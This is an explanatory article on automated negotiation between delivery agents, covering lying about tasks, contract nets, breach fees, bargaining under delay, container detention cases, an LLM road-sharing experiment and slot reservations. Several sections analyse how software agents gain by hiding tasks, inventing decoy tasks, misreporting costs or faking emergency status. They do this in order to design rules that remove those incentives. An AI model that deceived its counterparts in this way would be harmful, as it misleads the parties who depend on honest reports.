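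- **Modular:** two lists together cost the sum of their separate costs, minus the cost of the tasks they share. This holds when every stop has its own road from the depot, as A and B do.

The table shows which lies pay in at least some cases.

| Class | Fixed division | Lottery over any division | Lottery for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, decoy | Decoy |
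| Concave | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden | None |
| Modular | Hidden | Hidden | None |

In the subadditive class, the two lotteries deter all lies about phantom tasks only if the penalty for getting caught is high enough.

City streets have loops, so delivery vans usually belong in the first row, where the lottery for everything doesn't stop decoys. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also proved that a machine that knows its own list needs a longer route than the other's can construct a decoy that may help and never hurts, without seeing the other list. In practice, the gain may not be worth the trouble, since the decoy above saves 0.22 km and the carrier has to prepare an empty box, which a competitor sometimes has to deliver. The carriers could also agree to count only parcels with a sender's signed order.

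*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends the lottery for everything to more than two machines. It uses the Shapley value, which bases each machine's share on what it adds, averaged over every order in which the machines could join. As with two machines, phantom tasks always carry some risk of discovery, and a machine can gain from decoys in subadditive domains but not in concave ones.

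### Announcements, bids and awards

The product rule needs both complete lists at once. Carriers can also trade one job at a time, using an older protocol called the contract net. Smith designed it in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) for computers that share out the parts of a problem.

Suppose a carrier's refrigerated van breaks down at 7:00 with six crates for the supermarket on board. The carrier becomes the manager of this job and looks for a contractor:

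1. **Announcement.** The manager sends out a short description of the job, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. For example, it might ask for a refrigerated van that can reach the store by 10:00, with prices due by 7:30.
2. **Bid.** Each available carrier ranks the announcements it has received and bids on those that suit it.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and awards the job. It doesn't have to wait for the deadline if a bid is already good enough.

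Each role applies to only one job. A carrier can be the manager of one delivery and the contractor for another, and a contractor can split up its job and announce the parts.

In Smith's main example, a simulated network of sensors tracked vehicle traffic. All the computers were working on the same problem, so a sensor had no reason to misreport its position or type. Sandholm (1993) applied the protocol to dispatch centers of different companies, which traded deliveries for money. A center announces a delivery and the most it will pay, which is its estimate of what it would save by dropping the delivery from its routes. Another center calculates what adding the delivery would cost and bids that amount if it is below the maximum. If the first center would save €12 and the second can do the job for €7, the second takes over the delivery and the first pays it €7.

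If the cost estimates are good, this always moves work to carriers that can do it for less, but it gives the contractor no profit. A selfish carrier with a cost of €7 would therefore bid more than that. If it bid €11 and another carrier with a cost of €9 bid €10, the job would go to the carrier with the higher cost. Kraus's *An overview of incentive contracting* (1996) covers contracts between self-interested machines more generally, including how one machine can use rewards to get another to take on its tasks.

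Carriers that trade deliveries one at a time can also miss good trades. Suppose a carrier has two parcels for a remote village. Giving away one saves almost nothing, because the van still has to go there for the other, but giving away both saves the whole trip. Sandholm's system could therefore offer several deliveries as a package.

### Bidding on several jobs at once

Packages don't help if the two village jobs come from different managers. Suppose the village is 10 km from the depot and driving costs €1 per kilometer. One job there costs a carrier €20 and both together cost €22, so the second job costs €2 if the carrier wins the first and €20 if it doesn't. The carrier has to bid on both before it knows whether it has won either.

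Sandholm defines the two extremes with a cost function f for complete routes. If T is the carrier's current work and W is the other jobs it will win, adding job b costs f(T + W + b) − f(T + W). A safe bid uses the highest value of this cost over all possible sets W, and an opportunistic bid uses the lowest. In the village, a safe bid is €20, which a competitor can easily beat. An opportunistic bid is €2, which loses €18 if the carrier wins only that job.

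Winning more jobs can also raise the cost of each. A van with room for one more pallet can take either of two jobs cheaply, but winning both requires a second van. Bids in Sandholm's system were binding, so before bidding, a center checked that it could serve all its pending bids if they won. But to save computing time, it priced each new bid as if none of the pending ones would win. Sandholm accepted that this would occasionally produce a bad contract.

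The checks took longer as bids accumulated, and some centers received announcements faster than they could process them, so Sandholm had the centers ignore old announcements. The system also sent a message to every losing bidder, which Smith's protocol didn't do. A carrier that knows it has lost one job can immediately bid more accurately on the next.

### Contracts with a fee for breach

When bids are binding, a wrong guess is very expensive for a carrier. Sandholm and Victor Lesser later proposed leveled commitment contracts, which either side can leave by paying the other a fee set in advance. A higher fee makes the commitment stronger.

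Suppose the carrier bids €12 for each village job and has an 80% chance of winning each, independently of the other. It wins both 64% of the time and makes €24 − €22 = €2. It wins exactly one 32% of the time. If it then has to do that job, it loses €8, so its average profit is 0.64 × 2 − 0.32 × 8 = −€1.28 and a sensible carrier wouldn't make these bids. If it can instead pay €3 to drop the job, its average profit is 0.64 × 2 − 0.32 × 3 = €0.32.

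The manager may gain as well. Suppose its next-best bid was €13 and hiring a replacement after a breach costs €18. The contractor leaves 20% of the time, so the manager pays an average of 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (18 − 3) = €12.60, which is less than €13.

A side breaches strategically when it considers both whether leaving is worth the fee and what the other side may do. Suppose a contractor expects to earn €8 from a job, and either side must pay a €5 fee to leave. The contractor then gets an offer of another job that would earn it €15, but it can't do both. The manager may also have found a cheaper van. Both must decide at the same time, and if both leave, the fees cancel out.

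| | Manager leaves | Manager stays |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor leaves | €15 | €15 − €5 = €10 |
| Contractor stays | €15 + €5 = €20 | €8 |

The amounts are the contractor's earnings. If the manager is sure to stay, the contractor should leave and earn €10 instead of €8. But if there is more than a 2 in 7 chance that the manager will leave, the contractor does better by waiting for that to happen. The same reasoning applies to the manager. If both sides wait when the manager is paying €20 for a job that another van would do for €8, they carry out a contract that both would gain by ending. The contractor earns €7 less than it could have, and the manager pays €12 more than it had to.

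Sandholm and Lesser showed that these contracts can give both sides higher expected gains than unbreakable ones, even when both sides behave strategically. The contracts can also make deals possible that neither side would accept if it could not back out.

Ideally, the fee would equal the harm that a breach does to the other side, so that a carrier leaves only when it gains more than the other side loses. If a missed delivery costs the supermarket €12, the fee should be €12, but the supermarket has an incentive to report €30, and the carrier can't check. Later cancellations also do more harm, since one at 7:00 leaves time to find another van and one at 9:55 doesn't. Reflecting this would take a fee that rises as the slot approaches, rather than a single deposit like the €15 one for the 10:00 slot.

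### When costs are private

The results on lying about tasks assume that both sides can calculate the cost of any delivery list. A map is enough to calculate distance, but carriers care about money, and a competitor doesn't know what another carrier pays for electricity or loses when a van returns late. If van 1 can claim that each kilometer costs it twice as much as it does, a rule that prevents it from hiding parcels isn't enough to prevent lying.

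Zlotkin and Rosenschein took up part of this problem in a companion paper, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. In these domains, one machine's actions can help or hinder the other. Their example is two cars at an intersection. Each car's lane shows where it is going, but not how much getting there is worth to it. The paper compares a strict and a tolerant mechanism for cases in which this worth is private. The strict one is more stable but less efficient.

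If carriers can use money, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments can make honest cost reporting their safest choice. The payments have to change if a carrier can also misreport how reliable it is. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) study how to allocate tasks to machines that have private costs and may fail to complete their tasks.

One solution is to make the payment depend on whether the goods arrive. Suppose a delivery is worth €30 to the supermarket. Carrier X would spend €5 on the attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so the expected value of using it is 0.9 × 30 − 5 = €22. Carrier Y would spend €3 and succeeds 70% of the time, for an expected value of €18. The job should go to X. The winner receives €30 if it delivers and nothing if it fails, and in either case pays the expected value of the best alternative, here €18.

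If both are honest, X wins and expects to earn 0.9 × 30 − 18 − 5 = €4. If Y claims a success rate of 95%, its expected value appears to be €25.50 and it wins instead. But Y delivers only 70% of the time, so it expects to earn 0.7 × 30 − 22 − 3 = −€4. The scheme works only if a carrier that fails can pay the €22 and both sides agree on whether the goods arrived. At an unstaffed bay, the second condition raises the problem of receipts again.

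### When the same carriers meet every day

Another objection is that the theory treats each negotiation as if it were the only one. Two carriers at the same depot may trade every morning, and a carrier that lies today risks losing tomorrow's trades.

This matters most under the fixed division of stops, because both vans then have a reason to lie. If both hide their B parcels and declare only A, a coin toss sends one van to A, and both still have to drive to B. The van sent to A saves nothing and the other saves 6 km, for an average of 3 km.

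| | Van 2 honest | Van 2 hides its B parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Van 1 honest | 4 and 4 | 2 and 6 |
| Van 1 hides its B parcel | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

Each van saves more by hiding its parcel, whatever the other does. But if both hide their parcels, each saves only 3 km, compared with 4 km if neither does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

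Repeated trading can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose the carriers always have a 99% chance of trading again the next day, and a carrier that catches the other lying never trades with it again. Staying honest is worth 4 / 0.01 = 400 km in total. If the other carrier stays honest and has a chance q of discovering the lie each day, lying is worth 6 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − q)) km. Honesty is therefore better if q is above about 0.5%.

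Under the fixed division, however, the risk may be smaller than that. Van 1 goes to B as agreed and takes the hidden parcel with it. The other carrier could become suspicious only after many days, if van 1 almost never declared anything for nearby stops. The lie is easier to notice when a lottery assigns all the declared deliveries to one van, because a van that wins a free morning still has to leave the depot to deliver its hidden parcel.

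Another reason Zlotkin and Rosenschein want rules that work even in a single meeting is that new machines keep arriving in an open system. A threat to stop trading means little to a carrier that won't return. A rule that gives carriers no reason to lie is more useful at a depot where any carrier can turn up than at one that two carriers share for years, where an ordinary contract with occasional audits is probably enough.

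### Cooperation without an enforceable deal

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also assume that someone enforces the deals the machines make. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study what two selfish machines can achieve if each is free to choose any route. The machines have separate destinations but get through certain points faster together. For example, two vans might have to open a series of heavy gates, which takes less time if both are there.

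Each machine chooses its entire route in advance, knowing the other's start and destination. A pair of routes is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither machine could arrive earlier by changing only its own route. Shedlezki and Agmon proved that at least one stable pair always exists, although it may involve no cooperation. When the machines cooperate, they meet once, travel together and then separate for good. If a shared route is efficient, neither machine gains by leaving it and rejoining later.

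The end of the shared stretch causes most of the difficulty. In one example, two machines could cooperate at four points in a row. The second machine would like to continue to the fourth point, but the first prefers to leave at the third. The second machine then does better by leaving at the second point, which makes the first prefer to leave at the first point, so they cooperate only there. In other cases, the machines take a longer shared route to avoid a point where one of them would leave early. Both would arrive sooner by the direct route if they could commit to staying together.

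There may also be several stable pairs of routes, some better for one machine and some for the other. In simulations on grid maps, Shedlezki and Agmon compared ways of choosing among them, including picking the pair with the largest product of gains, the smallest total travel time or the best result for the worse-off machine. Each machine's travel time was nearly the same whichever method they used. Two owners could therefore agree on a simple rule, such as the smallest total travel time, without losing much time. But as cooperation saved more time at each point, the gap between the total travel time of the stable routes and the best possible total widened, so an enforceable contract would be most valuable when those savings are large.

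Unlike the carriers at the depot, these machines have no private information. Shedlezki and Agmon leave cases with limited information to future work. If an owner could misstate a van's destination, the van might get another van to wait at one gate, then leave that van behind at the next gate.

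## How one side gains by making the other wait

A machine can sometimes get better terms by delaying, if the delay is worse for the other side. By 10:01 the carrier's van is backed into the bay with chilled food on board and other customers expecting it. The store's robot can fill another shelf before coming out.

The cost of delay is what one side loses for each minute or round without an agreement. It may be a fixed sum, such as the carrier's €2 a minute, or a share of the deal's value, as with food that is losing shelf life. A deadline is the moment after which a deal is worth nothing to one side, perhaps because the van has to leave for its next slot. Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has paid a cost it cannot recover, such as the drive to the store.

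A delay is deliberate when a machine could proceed but its owner has programmed it to hold back for better terms. It is ordinary when, for example, a pallet is blocking the robot's aisle. In either case, the cameras on the van waiting at the bay show only that the robot hasn't arrived.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

The standard model of bargaining under delay comes from economist Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two sides have to agree on how to divide something. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes its own proposal in the next round. The number of rounds is unlimited, but each round of delay makes the deal worth less.

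Suppose a completed handover is worth €10 to the two companies together, and the van and the store's robot bargain over how to divide it. Each round of delay reduces the value of a given share to 80% of what it was for the van and 95% for the store. Let x be what the store keeps when it proposes, and y what the van keeps when it proposes.

1. If the store proposes, it should offer the van just enough to make rejecting pointless. By rejecting, the van would get y one round later, which is worth 0.8y now. So 10 − x = 0.8y.
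2. If the van proposes, the same reasoning gives 10 − y = 0.95x.
3. The two equations together give x = 8.33 and y = 2.08.

In general, the side that proposes first gets this share of the total:

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

Here d₁ is the fraction of its value that the first proposer keeps after a round of delay, and d₂ is the fraction that the other side keeps.

| First proposer | Store gets | Van gets |
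|---|---|---|
| Store | €8.33 | €1.67 |
| Van | €7.92 | €2.08 |

This solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the talks, even one the talks never reach. Kraus explains in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments* (2001) that this stricter standard rules out threats a machine would have no reason to carry out. The van can't get €9 by threatening to reject everything else, because once the store has offered €1.67, the van would gain nothing by rejecting it.

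The other side accepts the first proposal immediately, so nobody in the model waits. The store profits because it could make the van wait. A bay without queues is therefore poor evidence that the store isn't using its advantage.

Rubinstein also solved a version in which each side loses a fixed sum per round. With one round a minute and the earlier rates of €2 for the carrier and €1.50 for the store, the store would take the whole €10 if it proposed first. If the carrier's van proposed first, it would keep only €1.50. A difference of 50 cents a minute is enough to give the store at least €8.50, so the direction of these results is more believable than the exact amounts.

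### A worthwhile handover that never happens

Suppose driving to the bay costs the carrier €3. By the time the van arrives, the money has been spent whether or not the two sides agree, so it doesn't affect the bargaining. The van gets €2.08 at best and loses €0.92 on the trip. If the store proposes first, the van loses €1.33.

A carrier that foresees this should keep the van at the depot. Neither company then gets any of the €7 that the handover would have been worth after the cost of the drive. The store loses more, since it would have received about €8. At nine o'clock the store would willingly promise to take less at ten, but the carrier can't rely on that promise unless something enforces it, because at ten the robot's best strategy is still to ask for €8.33.

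The result depends on how much the van loses by waiting. If it kept 90% of its value per round instead of 80%, it would get €3.10 even when the store proposed first, and the trip would be barely profitable. A carrier might therefore buy thicker insulation or leave more slack in its schedule mainly to bargain better.

Faster communication would help much less. Two machines can exchange offers in milliseconds, and with rounds that short, it no longer matters who goes first. But if each side's value falls at the same rate over time as before, the store ends up with €8.13 and the van with €1.87.

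### If the van can leave

In the basic model, neither side can walk away. Rasmusen (2001), in notes on Rubinstein's paper, remarks that a right to exit has a "peculiarly different effect" from an ordinary fallback. An alternative helps the van only if it is better than the deal the van would have got anyway. Suppose the van could leave for another job when the store makes its offer. If that job is worth €1, the van's terms don't improve, because staying is worth €1.67 and the store's software can work that out. If the job is worth €3, the store has to offer €3.

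The van's right to leave matters more when the store gains from the delay itself. If the store's cold room is full, for example, it seems to have a reason to stall, because the waiting van provides free cold storage.

Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1991), in *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations*, studied two machines negotiating to share a resource. One keeps using it until they agree, while the other loses by waiting. Kraus and Wilkenfeld proved that, under certain conditions, the two still settle in the first or second round if the waiting machine can leave the negotiation.

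Christensen's lecture slides *Game Theory Examples* (2002) work through a case from a later book by Kraus. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) each have a robot on Mars, and NASA's antenna has broken. The agencies negotiate over how to divide 1,440 minutes on ESA's antenna, each worth $1,000 to whichever agency gets it. For every minute of talks, ESA earns $5,000 from its experiments and NASA loses $3,000 on a backup line. NASA can also give up on sharing. Giving up is worth $550,000 to NASA at the start and $1,000 less with each minute.

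Suppose NASA makes the first offer. ESA can refuse and, one minute later, offer NASA 552 minutes, just enough to keep it from leaving. ESA would then keep 888 minutes and have earned another $5,000, so it would accept an immediate deal only if it got at least 893 minutes. That would leave NASA with $547,000, less than the $549,000 it would get by waiting for the 552 minutes, after the cost of the delay. They therefore settle in the second round. ESA can't stall any longer, because NASA would leave and ESA would lose nearly $900,000 of antenna time.

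*Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* (1995), by Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Gilad Zlotkin, extends this work to machines with incomplete information. It presents a negotiation procedure that leads to efficient agreements without delay, even when some machines gain over time and others lose.

At a loading bay, a van's protection against a long wait depends on how easily its load can be sold elsewhere. A van carrying ordinary milk may find another buyer nearby, but one carrying yogurt in the supermarket's own packaging probably can't, so the store can keep it waiting much longer.

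The sides may also be able to hurt each other while they negotiate. The van could stay in the bay and delay the next supplier's truck, and the robot could leave to restock shelves. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, added such moves to Rubinstein's model. They found that if the sides are patient enough, the negotiation can have several stable outcomes, some of them wasteful, and agreement can be delayed even if both sides are rational and fully informed.

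### Hidden deadlines

So far, the van and the store have known each other's costs, but in practice a carrier is unlikely to tell a store when its van has to leave. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyzes two machines that have firm, private deadlines and can make and accept offers at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the machine facing it concedes everything.

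Suppose the van has to leave by 10:20 and the store can wait until 10:35, but neither knows the other's limit. At 10:05 the van considers offering an even split. A van that could stay until noon would have little reason to offer this, since it could probably outwait the store. The offer suggests an early deadline, so the store should reject it and wait. If the store accepted, it would reveal that it had been about to give in, and the van would learn that it had offered too much. So both stay silent until 10:20, when the van gives the store the whole €10.

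Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases the cost of delay and the machines' attitudes to risk don't affect what each side gets. In their model the van gets nothing and loses twenty minutes, whereas in the Rubinstein model it keeps €1.67 and nobody waits. Carriers therefore have a reason to hide their routes from stores, because a van's next appointment reveals its deadline.

Real negotiations rarely end so one-sidedly, but many end at the last minute. Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, explains these late agreements by assuming that some bargainers are stubborn. Rational bargainers, unsure when the deadline will arrive, imitate the stubborn ones and hold out.

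A programmer can easily make software refuse any offer below a fixed minimum. If the carrier's software never accepts less than €4, and the store has good evidence of this, the store does best to offer €4 and keep €6. If the store's software also will not accept less than €7, the two will never agree. People do something similar without being programmed. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that fairness and learning affected the results along with rationality. It could explain the size of the deviations from the model only by allowing for a bias toward refusing unequal offers.

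*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) studies bargainers who forget how far the talks have gone, which can delay an agreement. A negotiating program that restarts after a crash could likewise lose its record of earlier rounds.

### Charges for containers that truckers couldn't return

Freight companies already charge each other for delays. Truckers commonly bill a warehouse for "detention" if it keeps a vehicle beyond a free period, often two hours. Shipping lines use the same word for the fee they charge a customer or trucker who returns an empty container late. Demurrage is a similar charge for leaving a full container at the port too long. These charges are supposed to keep equipment moving, but they can make one company pay for a wait it couldn't avoid.

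The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), which regulates ocean shipping in the United States, issued a rule on such charges in 2020. Its first enforcement case under the rule was against the German shipping line Hapag-Lloyd. A trucking company, Golden State Logistics, had returned eleven empty containers between one and eleven days late at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, and Hapag-Lloyd charged at most $10,135 in total.

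Erin Wirth, the FMC's chief administrative law judge, describes in her *Initial Decision* (2022) how truckers booked appointments to return empty containers. By 4 p.m. each day, shipping lines told truckers which terminals would take their empty containers the next day. The trucker then had to find an appointment on that terminal's website and enter details of the container and the trailer under it. Sometimes the appointment disappeared before an employee had gathered all the details. Companies that book appointments they don't need can make a shortage of appointments worse.

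Wirth gave the example of 125 containers to return and only 100 appointments, where no charge, however high, can bring back the last 25. Hapag-Lloyd argued that the trucker or the cargo's owner was responsible for the delays and that its own conduct was reasonable. Wirth didn't find every charge unreasonable, but there weren't enough appointments on some of the days, and she ruled that Hapag-Lloyd had broken the law by refusing to waive the charges.

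She imposed a penalty of $822,220, about 80 times what Hapag-Lloyd had charged. In June 2022 the FMC approved a $2 million settlement instead, according to its announcement, *FMC Approves $2 Million Settlement Agreement with Hapag-Lloyd*. The money went to the US Treasury.

Two later agreements also returned money to customers. The FMC's *Two Shipping Lines Pay Civil Penalties Totaling $2.65 Million* reports that Ocean Network Express paid $1.7 million over charges for periods without appointments and agreed to refunds and waivers. Wan Hai paid $950,000 over charges related to the return of empty containers and refunded what it had collected on the disputed invoices. Neither company admitted breaking the law. Ocean Network Express also agreed to comply with the Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 2022. The FMC's *June 2022 Activity Report* (2022) states that the agency had published guidance on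 the parts of that law that took effect automatically.

The Hapag-Lloyd case shows that a company can collect money for another's delay without having caused it, and a company in that position has less reason to help end the delay. The case doesn't prove deliberate hold-up, because the terminals, which weren't parties to it, set the number of appointments. The cases also don't show how common the problem is, since the FMC chose which ones to pursue.

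A supermarket could likewise fine a carrier for missing a delivery window when the supermarket's booking software had no free slot. Their contract could suspend fines for any period in which the carrier asked for a slot and couldn't get one. Golden State's evidence was partly screenshots, which an employee usually took in the morning rather than at every attempt, but a van's software could log every refused request. The log would also have to show that the van was ready, because Golden State sometimes had no driver available when an appointment came up.

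### Language models bargaining over a road

Bargaining software can fail even when both sides would gain from an early deal, as an experiment from November 2026 shows. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of the language model Gemma 3 12B negotiate over road space. One copy represented all the automated vehicles on a road and the other all the human-driven ones.

In each round, each model chose a private bid (its target share of the road) and a public bid (the share it claimed), and wrote a message to the other side. If the two public bids added up to no more than 1, each side got what it claimed. Otherwise they tried again, for up to five rounds. Each additional round reduced the value of the result by 10% for both sides. If they never agreed, a default rule divided the road in proportion to the density of each kind of traffic.

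Delay reduced the value of a deal by the same percentage for both sides, so neither had the store's advantage. A default in the fifth round was worth 66% of the same division in the first (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), which gave both a reason to settle early. The researchers varied the traffic and the models' instructions over 1,080 negotiations. The table covers the 540 in which the models also received general information about traffic and safety.

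| Instructions | Agreements | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 32% | 3.8 |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 55% | 2.8 |
| Only the automated side fair | 84% | 1.8 |
| Both fair | 99% | 1.1 |

Two aggressive models agreed least often when both kinds of traffic were equally dense, in only one of 15 negotiations. Fair models agreed almost every time, but often claimed too little. In 27% of their negotiations, they did not reach a division that used more than 80% of the road. More information didn't always help the models. When only the human-driven side had instructions to be fair, the agreement rate rose from 55% to 70% after the researchers removed the traffic information. When the model had that information, it used human drivers' slower reactions to justify claiming more space.

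Zhou and colleagues published the full record of one failed negotiation between aggressive models. Automated traffic had a density of 0.7 and human-driven traffic 0.2, so the default would give the automated side 78% of the road and the human-driven side 22%. The automated side moved first in each round. The last column shows what the human-driven side could have had, after the discount, by claiming only what the automated side left.

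| Round | Automated side claims | Human-driven side claims | Value of accepting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Waiting worked well for the human-driven side because the automated side's concessions were larger than the losses from delay, but to keep that gain, the human-driven side had to accept an offer in the end. In the last round it could have taken 35% of the road, but it claimed 50%. It wrote in its private note that this would "avoid the worst possible fallback outcome", but the claim triggered the default, which gave it 22%, worth 0.15 after the discount. The automated side also made a mistake, since its final claim of 65% was well below the 78% it received when the talks failed.

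These were errors of arithmetic more than clever bargaining. Gemma 3 12B is a small model from 2025, and stronger models may not make them. The researchers ran only three trials for each combination of traffic and instructions, and the models represented whole populations of vehicles rather than single ones. A carrier could catch such errors by having ordinary code check each offer against the default before a language model can reject it.

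### Terms agreed before the van leaves

The most direct remedy for hold-up is to agree on the price while the van is still at the depot. The carrier hasn't yet spent the €3, and it loses less by waiting if the van can do other work. Suppose both sides now keep 95% of their value per round and bargain over the €7 left after the cost of the trip. If the store proposes first, it gets €3.59 and the carrier gets €3.41, plus €3 for the drive. Both do better than if the van stays at the depot.

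But the agreement has to hold after the van arrives. A fee for breach helps, but the store may find a reason to reopen the price, such as a dented crate. The contract could require both machines to finish the transfer first and settle any dispute over money later. That would remove the store's main source of pressure, the waiting van. The rule would need exceptions for problems that can't wait, such as spoiled food.

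The store could also pay the €3 for the drive in advance. Even if it then took €8.33 at the bay, the carrier would be €1.67 ahead and the store €5.33 ahead. The carrier could keep the money and not come, but an escrow company could prevent this by holding the payment until the van arrives.

### Waiting fees and defaults

A fee for each minute the van waits makes delay more expensive for the store and less expensive for the carrier, but it can easily be set too high. If waiting costs the carrier €2 a minute and the store €1.50, a fee of 25 cents a minute makes their costs equal. Above that, the advantage switches to the carrier in Rubinstein's fixed-cost bargaining model. If the fee covers the carrier's full €2, the van loses nothing by waiting while the store loses €3.50 a minute, so the carrier can reject offers until the store agrees to better terms. The fee should apply only to delays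 on the store's side, such as when the robot isn't at the bay, and not while the van is rejecting offers.

A free waiting period weakens the fee. If the first two hours are free, as in trucking, a store could cost this carrier up to €240 without paying anything. A free period of fifteen minutes would still allow for ordinary lateness and would limit the carrier's uncompensated cost to €30.

A default sets the terms that apply if the machines haven't agreed by a certain time. Suppose the default divides the value of the handover equally, the store makes the first and last offers, and the default applies one round after the last one. Working backward from the end gives what the van can expect:

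| Offers before the default | Van gets | Van's result after the €3 drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4.00 | +€1.00 |
| 3 | €3.44 | +€0.44 |
| 5 | €3.01 | +€0.01 |
| 7 | €2.69 | −€0.31 |
| No default | €1.67 | −€1.33 |

If the default applies after one offer, for example, the van can refuse and get €5 a round later, which is worth €4 now, so the store has to offer at least €4. The same default protects the van much less if it applies later. A default only helps if the machines carry it out, so the store's robot would have to unload the van on those terms even if its own software was programmed to seek more.

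### Reputation

The prospect of future business can deter hold-up, just as it can keep carriers honest about their parcels. Suppose the store and the carrier have agreed to split the €10 equally, and the carrier will stop coming if the store breaks the agreement. Taking €8.33 today gains the store €3.33 but costs it €5 on every later delivery. If p is the chance that each delivery will be followed by another, the store should keep its word when 5p / (1 − p) is more than 3.33, or when p is above 40%. Most regular suppliers easily meet this condition.

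The carrier also has to recognize hold-up. A store that demands €8.33 is easy to catch, but one that keeps each van waiting five extra minutes before agreeing to terms looks like a busy store. The carrier could compare waits on days when its vans accepted the first offer with waits on days when they refused it. If the vans that refused waited much longer on equally busy days, pallets in the aisle are an unlikely explanation. Small carriers may have too few deliveries for this comparison and would have to pool their records, which would reveal to competitors which stores they serve.

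## Booking docks, crossings and airspace, and abuse of the booking rules

Even if a price is agreed before a van leaves the depot, another supplier's truck may be in the bay when it arrives, so busy places take reservations. A reservation is a recorded right to use a particular slot. When two requests conflict, a priority rule decides which succeeds. The simplest is first come, first served. A no-show is a reservation whose holder neither uses it nor cancels it in time for anyone else to use the slot.

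Most booking systems rely on users to report when they will arrive, how long they need and how urgent their job is. Reservations are also often free, so users are tempted to book more than they need. If the carrier isn't sure when its van will arrive, it can reserve the supermarket's bay for 10:00, 10:10 and 10:20 and decide on the road which one to use. The two spare slots are free and may save it a wait, but two other carriers can't book, and the bay stands empty for twenty minutes.

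### Crossings where driverless cars reserve their passage

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, designed a crossing where driverless cars book their way across instead of waiting for a green light. A computer at the crossing, the intersection manager, handles each car as follows:

1. **Request.** The car sends its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how quickly it can accelerate and brake.
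2. **Simulation.** The manager treats the crossing as a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path over them, with a margin for errors in timing and steering. It first tries a path on which the car accelerates as hard as it can, then one at constant speed.
3. **Decision.** If another car has already reserved a tile that the path needs at that moment, the manager refuses. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that tells the car how to accelerate.
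4. **Crossing.** A car may enter only with a reservation. If it is going to be late, it cancels. If the manager has refused it, it slows down and asks again.

As in VDA 5050, a lost message can cause a delay but not a collision. In simulations of a crossing with three lanes from each of four directions, the average delay stayed at or below about 0.35 seconds even in heavy traffic. A simulated stop sign added about three seconds in light traffic. These figures are for driverless cars only. Where people also drive, the crossing needs traffic lights. Dresner and Stone's mixed version lets driverless cars through on red when the tiles are free.

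In the first version, cars could obstruct each other by booking too early, even though none was acting selfishly. When the car at the front of a queue couldn't get a reservation, cars behind it, expecting to speed up soon, reserved tiles that it needed. The front car blocked them, so they eventually had to cancel, and the cycle could repeat many times. The manager can't detect the cars' positions, so it estimates each car's distance by multiplying its reported arrival speed by the time left until it arrives. After refusing a car, the manager now refuses more distant cars in that lane until a closer one has a reservation.

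Dresner and Stone argue that cars have no incentive to misreport their arrival, presumably because a car that did would get a reservation it couldn't use. But cancelling is free, so a car that hasn't chosen a route could reserve two crossings and use only one.

The design limits some other abuses. A slow car occupies tiles for longer, so the manager refuses any constant-speed crossing below 10 meters per second. To stop cars from flooding it with requests, it ignores a car for up to half a second after refusing its request, and for less if the car is about to arrive. False emergency claims are harder to prevent. An ambulance can mark its request as an emergency, and the manager then gives reservations only to cars in the ambulance's lane. Any car that copied the mark would clear its own path, so Dresner and Stone suggest a secret key or a similar cryptographic check. This would stop other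 vehicles from posing as ambulances, but an ambulance crew could still use the key when there is no emergency.

First come, first served also doesn't account for how much each car would lose by waiting. In Vasirani and Ossowski's *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), the cars bid, and the manager looks for the compatible set of requests with the highest total value. If one car bids 7 to turn left across the paths of two others, which bid 4 and 5 to go straight on, the manager should accept the two smaller bids because they total 9. The crossings of a city also compete as sellers, with prices that follow demand, so that some cars choose a cheaper route.

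### Drone flights over Texas

Rival drone companies already book airspace to keep their flights apart. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorized the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace near Dallas. The companies manage the traffic themselves under the agency's oversight.

Drone operators such as Wing and Flytrex use a standard called ASTM F3548-21. Before a flight, the operator's software has to fetch the flight intents that other operators have filed nearby, plan around them, and publish its own. A flight intent consists of blocks of airspace with start and end times. For example, if Wing has filed a block from 12:00 to 12:04 and a Flytrex drone would cross it at 12:02, Flytrex can choose another path or leave a few minutes later. Among flights of equal priority, this amounts to first come, first served.

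The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes field tests of the standard with six companies, including Wing. The tests ended in April 2023 and covered conflict detection, closed areas, priority flights, and conformance monitoring, which checks that a drone stays within its filed blocks. According to a working paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the industry asked for a working system in 2023 and the FAA chose North Texas as the starting point. The scheme covers only uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet, and according to an FAA presentation, participants signed letters of intent to share their data.

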